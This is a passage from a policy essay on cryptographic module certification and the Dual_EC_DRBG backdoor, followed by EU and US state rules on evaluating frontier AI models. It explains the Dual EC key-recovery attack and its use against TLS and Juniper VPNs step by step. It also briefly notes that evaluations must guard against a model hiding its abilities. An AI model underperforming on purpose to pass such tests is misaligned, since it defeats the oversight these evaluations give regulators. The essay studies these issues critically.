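NIST published FIPS 140-2 in 2001. The US Secretary of Commerce approved its replacement, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, and the validation programme began accepting submissions under it in September 2020. The programme stopped accepting new FIPS 140-2 modules in April 2022. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that existing certificates could stay active until 21 September 2026, when NIST moved the remaining ones to its historical list. Replacing the standard therefore took seven and a half years from approval.

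That delay is weaker evidence of a frozen method than it might seem, because NIST described FIPS 140-3 as containing few major technical changes. For an agency using a FIPS 140-2 module in 2025, the age of the software was a more serious risk than the standard, which researchers had not discredited.

NIST was fairly lenient about products without a replacement, telling agencies to continue using their FIPS 140-2 modules until replacements became available. Agencies may keep modules from the historical list in existing systems after judging the risk themselves, but should not choose them for new systems.

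FedRAMP gave cloud providers three options:

- Move to a module with a FIPS 140-3 certificate.
- Stay on the old module until its replacement has a certificate, and record this as an open vulnerability.
- Move early to the replacement, before it has a certificate, and record that as an open vulnerability.

FedRAMP called the backlog NIST's problem and told providers that it "cannot and will not help you make a decision". A provider whose vendor was still in the queue had to report a vulnerability whatever it did, unless it could switch to another vendor's certified module. The report can help an agency track a temporary risk, but it doesn't show which of the two modules is safer.

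### Quantum-resistant algorithms

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet traffic and digital signatures. NIST published standards for replacements in August 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. It finalised its plan for the change in October 2026 in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026). The plan deprecates the older methods after 2030 at every approved key size, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

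Products that regulated organisations are allowed to use have lagged behind in adopting quantum-resistant cryptography. Hurst counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026, of which 23 covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA and only 14 covered ML-DSA. By then, browsers already used quantum-resistant key agreement, and OpenSSL used it by default. Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, so an ordinary person's browser may have protected some data better than a federal system that had to wait for a certificate.

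Some of this delay was unavoidable, since laboratories could not test final versions of the algorithms before NIST published them. The pace also picked up late in 2026. NIST issued six of the eight software certificates that covered ML-DSA and were active in December in November alone. Archer (2026) reports in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that another module, from SafeLogic, had finished laboratory testing and entered the government queue on 19 May 2026. On 30 November the module was still at the comments stage.

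FedRAMP's update stream does not help here because its October note excludes the new algorithms. Ivezic reports one way around the problem, since NIST's final plan confirms that hybrid key exchange, which combines an older method with a quantum-resistant one, can satisfy FIPS 140. Signatures are harder because a product that needs ML-DSA signatures has to use one of the few modules certified for them, and its maker then has to build that module into a new release. Hurst complains that an organisation can have a deadline for moving and no product that lets it comply.

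### What validation achieves

The strongest argument for the programme is that most buyers cannot judge encryption for themselves. Bad encryption looks the same as good encryption to its user, and a vendor can claim almost anything. 808bits credits FIPS 140 with driving a generation of worthless products off the market and considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum for buyers. The known-answer tests also catch basic mistakes with little effort, since an algorithm that gives a wrong answer fails.

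The mistakes that laboratories catch are harder to count. Laboratories report faults to the vendor, which corrects them before the module goes to the government. The public list of certificates shows only the modules that passed, so a laboratory that found serious flaws in half its modules would have the same record there as one that found none. Reviewers often have questions, as the 52 modules waiting for laboratories to answer comments in November 2026 show, but a question may concern a missing document rather than a security flaw.

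Certified products have also had serious flaws. 808bits lists several, including ROCA, a weakness in the way some chips generated RSA keys, and Dual_EC_DRBG, a compromised random number generator whose constants vendors could not change without losing validation. It also describes a certified version of the YubiKey, a small login device, that FIPS 140's required self-tests made weaker than the ordinary model.

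There are also signs of checkbox compliance. A sales engineer told 808bits that over 90% of customers who bought one vendor's certified hardware security modules (devices that guard cryptographic keys) ran them with the certified settings switched off. The figure is second-hand and its source is unnamed, but a buyer can meet a purchasing rule with a certificate and then use the product in a way the laboratory never tested.

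### Automating the tests

NIST has automated the checks on individual algorithms, but the rest of the process still depends heavily on written evidence. Laboratories address each test requirement separately, and reviewers read the results. NIST's automation project aims to have laboratories send test evidence in a structured format that computers can process, which would speed up both submission and review.

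*Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) is a draft guide to automating validation. It was published in April, and NIST took comments until 1 June. A month before publication, NIST had finalised a report on the project's status as of September 2024, according to *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* by atsec, a testing laboratory that helped with the project. So far the results are mainly demonstrations and guides. In April 2026 NIST attributed its progress on the queue to interim validations and said the benefit of automated processing was still to come.

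Hesse suggested going further by rerunning the algorithm tests after every fix and publishing how out of date each certificate is. On NIST's current list, he complained, a module untouched since 2019 looks the same as one with eleven patches. Continuous testing would let vendors release many fixes without a long wait, but known-answer tests would not have caught the timing flaw in OpenSSL 3.1.2, because the module's signatures were correct.

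## Dual_EC_DRBG, a compromised algorithm in a mandated standard

A known-answer test shows that a product computes an algorithm correctly, but not that the algorithm is safe. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). Anyone who holds a certain secret number can predict its output. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and also helps to protect the government's own, supplied the generator's constants and could have kept that number. Unlike password expiry, which made sense when organisations first adopted it and later became outdated, Dual EC was a bad choice from the start, and cryptographers objected to it before NIST published the standard.

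### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

A computer setting up an encrypted connection must generate a key that nobody else can guess. It collects a little true randomness from unpredictable events inside the machine and expands it with a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that keeps a secret internal state. Each time a program requests random data, the generator updates the state and derives output from it. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the generator's later output.

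Some of this output is public. When a browser connects to a website, each side sends the other a random value that any eavesdropper can read, and the same generator may then produce the secret key. The public values must reveal nothing about the secret ones.

### How the generator worked

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy an equation and can be added together by a fixed rule. Adding s copies of a point P together gives the point sP. A computer can do this quickly even if s is a 256-bit number, but there is no publicly known practical way to recover s from P and sP on an ordinary computer.

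The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If x( ) stands for the first coordinate of a point and s is the current state, the generator calculates:

output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(sP)

Suppose that an eavesdropper knows a number d for which P = dQ. The attack then takes three steps:

1. The eavesdropper sees 240 of the 256 bits of x(sQ) and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16. About half of them match a point on the curve, which leaves some 32,768 candidates for sQ.
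2. The eavesdropper multiplies each candidate by d. For the right one, d × sQ = s × dQ = sP.
3. The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The eavesdropper uses it to predict the next output and compares the prediction with the real output, which shows which candidate was right.

Nobody can feasibly calculate d from P and Q alone, but the person who chooses the points can easily know it. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a page on a website that cryptographers set up to document the affair, gives the method. The designer picks a number e, sets Q = eP, and calculates d as the inverse of e in the arithmetic that applies to multiples of P. To rule this out, a designer can derive Q from a published seed with a hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and nobody learns how Q relates to P.

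### Warnings before the standard

Even with every known shortcut, Dual EC was about a hundred times slower than the other generators in the same standard, according to *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014). Its supporters argued that its security rested on a single well-studied mathematical problem. Don Johnson, who presented it at a NIST workshop in July 2004, called this "increased assurance".

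Dual EC's output was also slightly uneven. Only about half of all 256-bit numbers are the first coordinate of a point on the curve, and discarding 16 bits hides most but not all of the resulting pattern. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe two papers that made this objection while NIST was still editing the standard. In March 2006 the Norwegian researcher Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper in which he called the generator flawed, although he thought the practical effect was modest. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven improved his attack and judged the generator insecure. NIST published the standard in June with Dual EC as one of its four generators.

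Discarding many more bits would have stopped both attacks. It would also have closed the back door, because the eavesdropper would have had too many candidates to try. NIST's *SP 800-90* (2007), the revised edition of the standard, let implementers discard more than 16 or 17 bits but argued against it, partly because it would slow the generator.

Warnings about the two points were mostly private. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the two NIST authors of the standard, asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key, which would be the secret number. He added that Q could have been generated more openly, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had missed the significance at the time.

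In January 2005 Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom, applied for a patent that described how to use the back door and how to avoid it. The application became public in July 2006, a month after the standard, and almost nobody noticed. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the same problem in 2005 with the American committee drafting a parallel standard.

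NIST depended on the NSA because it lacked its own expertise in this area. In an internal draft about the security of Dual EC, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked "one of the NSA guys" or another specialist to check it. Later in the draft, he admitted to "really blowing smoke".

### The clause about certified products

The NSA responded to the concern about the points by assuring the committee that it had generated them in a secure, classified way. The NSA wanted devices that already used these points to be able to pass FIPS 140 validation, and it thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own. NIST added an appendix explaining how.

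Section A.2 of the appendix allows an implementation to use other points if they are "verifiably random", and sets out a procedure that derives each point from a seed. It still recommends the published points, "to avoid using potentially weak points". But under section A.1, one of the listed curves, with its published points, "shall be used in applications requiring certification under FIPS 140-2". A vendor that followed the safer procedure therefore could not get a certificate for its Dual EC implementation.

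Bernstein and colleagues found the same restriction in NIST's instructions for testing laboratories, which provided tests only for the published points. They traced the clause to a June 2004 draft. The drafters left it unchanged when they later added the section on alternative points. No public document explains why, so it may have been an oversight. The restriction also undermines a defence that NIST still gives on its website, that it "initially mitigated" the weakness by providing a way to generate other points, because agencies and vendors that needed certificates could not use that method. Kelsey said in 2013 that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever used it.

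FIPS 140-2 did not require anyone to choose Dual EC. It accepted any of the four generators in the standard, as DavidJohnston (2014) pointed out in *A new Dual EC DRBG flaw*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN. This makes crowding out hard to argue, because a vendor could get the same certificate with a faster generator that nobody suspected.

### Six years on the approved list

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Ferguson, both at Microsoft, made the possible back door widely known in a short talk at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. They said they were not accusing NIST of putting it there on purpose. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances.

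NIST replied to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, and that it was "not withdrawing the algorithm at this time". Such evidence would have been very hard for a critic to provide, because the numbers leave no trace in a product's output and the only likely evidence was a confession or a leak.

Dual EC remained in commercial products after 2007, although most cryptographers assumed that it was dead by the end of that year. By late August 2013, NIST's validation list contained 401 implementations of the generators in the standard, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013), and Bernstein and colleagues found Dual EC in dozens of commercial libraries. Many of these products may never have used it. In a release reprinted by Dark Reading, NIST explained that most of the listed modules included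 more than one generator and might use another by default.

BSAFE, a set of encryption libraries that RSA Security sold to software developers, used Dual EC by default. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, responded in a speech two months later. He said that the market for the company's encryption tools was increasingly limited to the federal government and its suppliers, and that the default "allowed us to meet government certification requirements".

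Coviello's explanation covers why RSA used an approved generator, but not why it picked the slowest of the four. If Reuters was right about the payment, that explains the choice better. Still, certification made the choice easy to defend. A developer who bought BSAFE and kept the default settings got a generator on the government's approved list, and had no obvious reason to look for the 2007 conference talk about its possible backdoor.

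### Attacks on real connections

Shumow and Ferguson had shown that the attack worked on a long enough stretch of output. Real connections reveal only short pieces of it, so Checkoway and colleagues tested whether an eavesdropper could read web traffic protected by TLS. Because they did not know the secret number for the official points, they chose their own Q, whose secret number they knew, and put it into four existing libraries. They then tried to decrypt recorded connections on a cluster of 16 processors.

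| Library | Dual EC the default? | Longest time to break a connection |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C and C++ | Yes | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | 63 minutes, or 183 with data from only one connection |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | No | From about 1 second to 83 minutes or more |

The attack times vary because of small programming decisions. The C version of BSAFE sent enough consecutive random bytes for the quick attack described above. The Java version revealed only 28 of the 30 bytes in a block, so the attacker had to guess another 16 bits, which multiplied the number of attempts by 65,536. OpenSSL mixed in the time and other changing values, and an attacker who could not guess them needed much longer. For the three libraries other than OpenSSL, breaking a connection cost at most about a dollar in electricity.

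The OpenSSL library needed a repair because a fault in Dual EC's self-test shut the generator down as soon as a program started it. The fault did not occur in the library's test mode, so the validation tests missed it. OpenSSL had a certificate covering an algorithm that could not run, and probably nobody had ever tried to use it there.

To find out how many websites were exposed, the researchers contacted servers across the internet. Of the 21.8 million that answered, 720 carried a marker that the Java version of BSAFE adds to its connections. About 2.7 million seemed to use SChannel, but those were at risk only if someone had switched Dual EC on. The scan could not count servers using the C version of BSAFE, which doesn't add its marker by default, and it did not cover equipment inside private networks. The known exposure of public websites was therefore small, although the attack also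 works on traffic recorded years earlier.

Certification also slowed the clean-up. OpenSSL's developers had begun removing Dual EC from their certified module by April 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues noted that the FIPS process made the removal expensive. In the meantime, the developers left the fault in place because it stopped anyone from using the generator.

### The Juniper firewalls

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and government agencies used these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices or between an employee and the office. The code let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt that traffic. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a shorter version of a 2016 paper by Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, reconstructs what happened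 from dozens of ScreenOS releases.

Juniper had added Dual EC in October 2008, with its own Q. It intended to feed the output through a second generator, X9.31, which would have hidden the pattern an attacker needs. But the two parts of the program shared a counter. The Dual EC step set the counter to 32, and the X9.31 loop ran only while the counter was below 32. With the default settings, X9.31 never ran, and the device sent out raw Dual EC output. The device also sends a random value unencrypted, and in the same release Juniper lengthened that value from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes, so the old length would have been safe.

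In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another. Official releases then carried the intruder's Q for more than three years. The researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and decrypted three kinds of VPN connection, using only a recording of each connection.

In October 2013, after the news about the NSA, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS used Dual EC in a way that "should not be vulnerable". The company was wrong about the second generator, and by then it was also unknowingly shipping the intruder's Q. After the discovery in 2015, Juniper first restored its original Q. It committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

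An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its approved generator, without noticing that X9.31 never ran. The certificate did not depend on Dual EC, which is probably also why Juniper could choose its own Q. The case is therefore good evidence of how little a certificate could reveal, though it does little to show that the certification clause forced a vendor into a bad choice. Examining the output would not have exposed the change of Q, because the two versions look equally random without the secret number.

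Juniper has not explained why it adopted Dual EC or how it made its first Q, despite public questions to its security chief and a congressional hearing. Nobody outside the company can tell whether someone could already decrypt the traffic between 2008 and 2012.

### What is known about the NSA's intentions

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, *ProPublica* and the *Guardian* reported on a secret NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption, using documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The *Times* did not name Dual EC, but it described a 2006 NIST standard with a fatal weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007. Some parts of the story are much better supported than others.

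| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The NSA designed Dual EC and supplied P and Q | Public statements by Kelsey of NIST |
| It stopped Johnson from discussing a more open way to choose Q | Johnson's 2004 email, which NIST released in 2014 |
| It knew by 2005 that a back door was possible | Kelsey's account, and records of the patent application |
| It built the weakness on purpose | Classified memos that, according to the *Times*, "appear to confirm" this |
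| It paid RSA to make Dual EC the default | Reuters |
| It kept the secret number | Inference, since nobody has published the number |
| It used the number to read traffic | Inference, since the published experiments show only that it could have |

One of the leaked documents also describes how the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard, according to Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*. The agency also influenced the international standard. In 2003 the American delegation objected to an entire draft that 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved and submitted a 153-page replacement with the same P and Q. The final 2005 version included Dual EC.

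Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, offered an innocent explanation in May 2014: the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to touch something so slow and ugly. He also challenged critics to create their own points and show that the attack worked in real life, and claimed that no one had. Checkoway and colleagues had published that experiment the month before. George's account also does not explain the payment to RSA or the instruction to Johnson.

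There is a strong case that Dual EC contained a deliberate back door, but NIST had reason to reject it even without proof of one. NIST knew in 2006 that the generator was slow, that its output was biased, and that somebody might hold a key to it.

### Withdrawal and review

NIST reopened the standard for comment five days after the press reports and advised against using Dual EC. In April 2014 it published a draft without the generator, explaining that the public had no confidence in Dual EC. Laboratories stopped testing Dual EC for validation that year (NIST, 2015). NIST published the final revision in June 2015, almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

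Once NIST decided to remove Dual_EC_DRBG, it planned no transition period, whereas the payment card industry gave merchants years to stop using early TLS. Removal was easier for NIST because its standard already contained three approved replacements. The revised standard also separated requirements that a laboratory can test from recommendations that it cannot.

The affair also led NIST to review how it writes cryptographic standards. In 2014 it published a draft description of its process and asked its outside advisory committee to examine the process. That July, the committee urged NIST to hire more cryptographers and to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST issued the final version in 2016, but the law still requires it to consult the NSA.

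## What current laws require of AI capability evaluations

The main laws on advanced AI require developers to evaluate their models, or to publish how they do so, and leave most of the choice of method to the developer. They contain no list of approved tests, unlike FIPS 140, which has a list of approved algorithms. A method could still become mandatory in practice, because regulators, auditors and standards bodies have to fill in what the laws leave open.

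### The EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The requirements that protocols be "standardised" and reflect the "state of the art" can conflict, because agreeing on a standard takes time and better methods may appear in the meantime. A provider with a new and better test could meet the "state of the art" requirement but not the "standardised" one.

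The Act does fix one measurement, presuming that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold only determines which models the duty covers, but it can still go out of date. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models, many of them well behind the most advanced, could pass the threshold within a few years. The European Commission can update the threshold, and the experts urged it to also consider thresholds based on capabilities.

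### The Code of Practice

The Commission published that guidance, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, along with the drafters' statement. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories agree to run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations that suit the model and the risk. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities nobody thought to look for. The Code doesn't require any particular method. Its examples range from question sets to human uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

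Appendix 3 of the chapter describes what good testing involves:

- Elicitation must at least match what the people likely to misuse the model could manage, and must reduce the risk that the model hides its abilities.
- The tools in the test must match those the model is likely to have in use.
- Testers need enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Testers need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field.
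- Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider searches early and finds none, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

Most of these conditions concern the quality of the testing, so a provider can replace an old benchmark without asking permission. The elicitation rule also makes it harder to get a reassuring score by testing half-heartedly. The 20-day figure is an example rather than a limit, but a developer in a hurry to release a model may treat 20 days as enough. Daníelsson and colleagues made a similar complaint about bank capital rules, saying that the one-year minimum for past market data had become the maximum in practice.

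The exemption for similar models is the part of the Code most vulnerable to outdated tests. A provider may skip outside evaluation of a new model if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than an earlier "safe reference model" on light-weight benchmarks. Suppose both models score 97% on a hacking benchmark. On a harder test, the earlier model might score 20% and the new one 60%, but the easy benchmark can't measure that difference because both models have solved nearly all of it.

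The Code guards against this by requiring that the benchmarks be state of the art and that the provider allow a safety margin for measurement error. The exemption also fails if there are other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. These conditions would rule out the benchmark in the example, but only if someone noticed it was saturated. The provider saves time and money by not noticing, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators most likely to point it out.

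The Code has a recital, an introductory passage that guides how to read the rest, which recognises providers that achieve equal or better safety outcomes by other, more efficient means. It says their innovations merit consideration for wider adoption. This leaves room for other methods based on their outcomes, but the wording is loose. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft are more definite, since a signatory that departs from certain listed security measures must use alternatives that meet the same objective. The outcome of an evaluation is knowledge about a risk, and it is hard to show that two tests provide the same amount of knowledge.

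The Code also needs revision from time to time. Signatories must reassess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, but this doesn't update the Code itself. The drafters asked the Commission to announce an updating mechanism when it published the Code, with reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, to issue guidance between reviews. A review every two years would be more frequent than the payment card industry's last major revision cycle, in which it took almost four years to replace its 2018 standard.

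### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, require changes, and order a company to withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

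The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes technical dialogues with providers as the AI Office's preferred first step, before any use of its formal powers. A provider can use these dialogues to explain why it has changed a test. But the dialogues are private, so other developers and researchers can't easily learn which methods the AI Office has accepted.

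The Code is voluntary, but companies have reasons to sign it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other providers to expect more requests for information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not. Ohio's data protection law similarly rewards firms for following NIST's voluntary framework. In both cases, a company may choose another method but gives up an advantage if it does.

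Christoph also describes how a single provider could become bound to a particular evaluation method. If the AI Office raises a concern and the provider offers commitments in response, the Commission can make those commitments legally binding. A promise to run a particular test before every release would then become a prescriptive rule, and the provider could not simply drop the test when a better one appeared.

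The AI Office has few staff to supervise general-purpose models. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that it have at least 160 by 2030. A small office has reason to prefer evidence it can check quickly, such as whether a provider gave its testers 20 days, over a long argument about whether the test was good.

### When the EU may require a test

Under the EU principle of proportionality, any measure the Commission demands must be suitable for its purpose, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, which AI Office staff wrote in a personal capacity with outside researchers, applies these conditions to AI tests.

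A suitable evaluation must give the regulator useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, scientifically rigorous, specific to that risk, and sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in what models can do. A test that nearly every model passes, or nearly every model fails, does little to detect such changes. An evaluation is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit, given the risk and the size of the provider.

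The article works through three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

| Test | What the model faces | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Code segments with planted flaws, pointed out to the model | Low |
| BountyBench | Conditions closer to those of working security experts, with a wider range of tasks | Considerable work to set up |
| CyberGym | The largest and most varied set of flaws | Probably the highest |

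HonestCyberEval points out the flaw to the model, so a model that fails the test is unlikely to succeed in the real world, where nobody does this. Passing shows much less about how the model would do there. A regulator could therefore begin with this cheap test and require BountyBench or CyberGym only if the model did well or there were other signs of risk. All three tests are useful because each gives the best information available for some budget.

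This reasoning gives the EU a legal argument against frozen methods. Requiring a test is no longer suitable once it stops detecting differences between models, and no longer necessary if a cheaper test becomes just as informative. None of the older cases had such a rule, so a merchant couldn't avoid changing passwords every 90 days by showing that the requirement did little good.

The argument will mostly help when a test is too expensive, though, because providers have good reason to challenge a costly requirement and almost no reason to challenge a cheap, outdated test that makes their models look safe. There is also no settled way to compare how informative two evaluations are, so the regulator has to rely on judgement, and courts generally leave it some discretion on complex technical questions.

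### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly regulated what developers publish about their testing.

| Law | In force | Who chooses the tests | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer, though a state office can make rules | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with the main duties from January 2028 | The developer | Yearly audit from January 2028 |
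| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | In stages from January 2027 to January 2029 | The outside verifier | Voluntary |

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must also describe the developer's approach to standards and industry best practices, its capability thresholds and its use of outside assessors. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

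An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". But developers must comply with their own frameworks, so a test they promise to run in a framework is binding. Suppose a framework says the company will run a certain hacking benchmark before every release and treat a score of 50% as a warning. The company can replace the benchmark without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

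Developers can update their tests more easily than any mandate in the older cases allowed. OpenSSL's users, for example, had to wait about 19 months for a certified version of new encryption software. But developers can also use this freedom to switch to a weaker test. The main restraints are that they must explain the change publicly and may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The freedom also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because naming fewer tests leaves them fewer promises to break. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

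New York's law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike California's, it gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That authority may or may not extend to specifying which tests developers must run, but a regulator can generally change its own rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

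The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up and that mandatory transparency is therefore the right place to start. The cybersecurity and banking cases support the concern about prescriptive rules. But transparency works only if readers can tell a good test from a poor one and do something about the poor one.

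### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires large AI developers to hire an independent outside auditor every year from 2028, the first such requirement in the country. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's rules on frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

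The audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework specifies an outdated hacking test, an auditor can confirm that the developer ran it, recorded the score and applied its own threshold, and then issue a clean report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) quotes the duty to recommend improvements to "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", which is narrower than a duty to recommend a better test. The law requires auditors to have technical expertise, so they may well object to a bad test, but the reporting duties do not require them to give an opinion on it. Similarly, FISMA reviewers could certify a system with weak security if the paperwork described it accurately.

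An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". "Generally accepted auditing standards" is a term from financial auditing, where it means a body of written professional standards. Frontier AI has no standards as settled as these, so the firms that carry out the first audits will strongly influence what becomes accepted. Later auditors who follow common practice will be easier to defend in court than those who try something new.

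The same text would let Illinois designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least as strict in certain respects. A developer could then comply with Illinois law by following the designated rules. If federal officials required a particular test, Illinois could effectively adopt it by listing the document that requires it on a website.

### California's verification organisations

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must regularly review its criteria to reflect new technology and practice. No developer has to hire a verifier,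 and the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

An earlier version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one covering the minimum needed to comply with state law and another rewarding systems that went well beyond it. The commission would have reviewed both sets every year and let independent experts propose standards, according to the same Assembly committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The final law drops the commission and lets verifiers use their own methods.

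Verifiers can compete and replace their tests as the field changes, which reduces the risk that a single official method will stay in use after it is outdated. But a developer that pays for its own assessment may choose the verifier whose tests are easiest to pass, which was also the worry about cheap PCI DSS audits. The law bars payment that depends on the result, but a verifier can still lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. The main protection is the agency's power to reject applicants or suspend verifiers that fail to follow appropriate standards.

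The companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out audits needed for compliance with state law. According to the bill's digest, published by CalMatters, it also lets people report auditors' misconduct through the registry. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.

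Developers may feel pressure to get audits even under a voluntary scheme. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 counts as relevant evidence, although it doesn't settle the case. A developer that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to get one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive she saw the laws as a first step towards a system with more "required or expected audits".

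### Proposals in Congress

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on frontier models when Illinois acted, and the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act". It would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations. Large developers would have to hire these organisations for audits. Virginia's legislature directed officials to study whether such a system would work.

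Some developers want a stricter law. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Three months earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and the automation of AI research. Under his proposal, which he compared to aviation safety, regulators could block a model that failed.

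A law that let regulators block a product would need a pass mark. Regulators can't fairly block a product without saying what it failed, and a company that loses a lot of money from the decision will probably challenge the test. Blocking powers would therefore push the government to set a testing method more firmly than any of the state laws do. Anthropic argued for caution in 2024, writing that the right standards weren't yet obvious and that people would have to learn by building a trial version of the system.

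### Other countries

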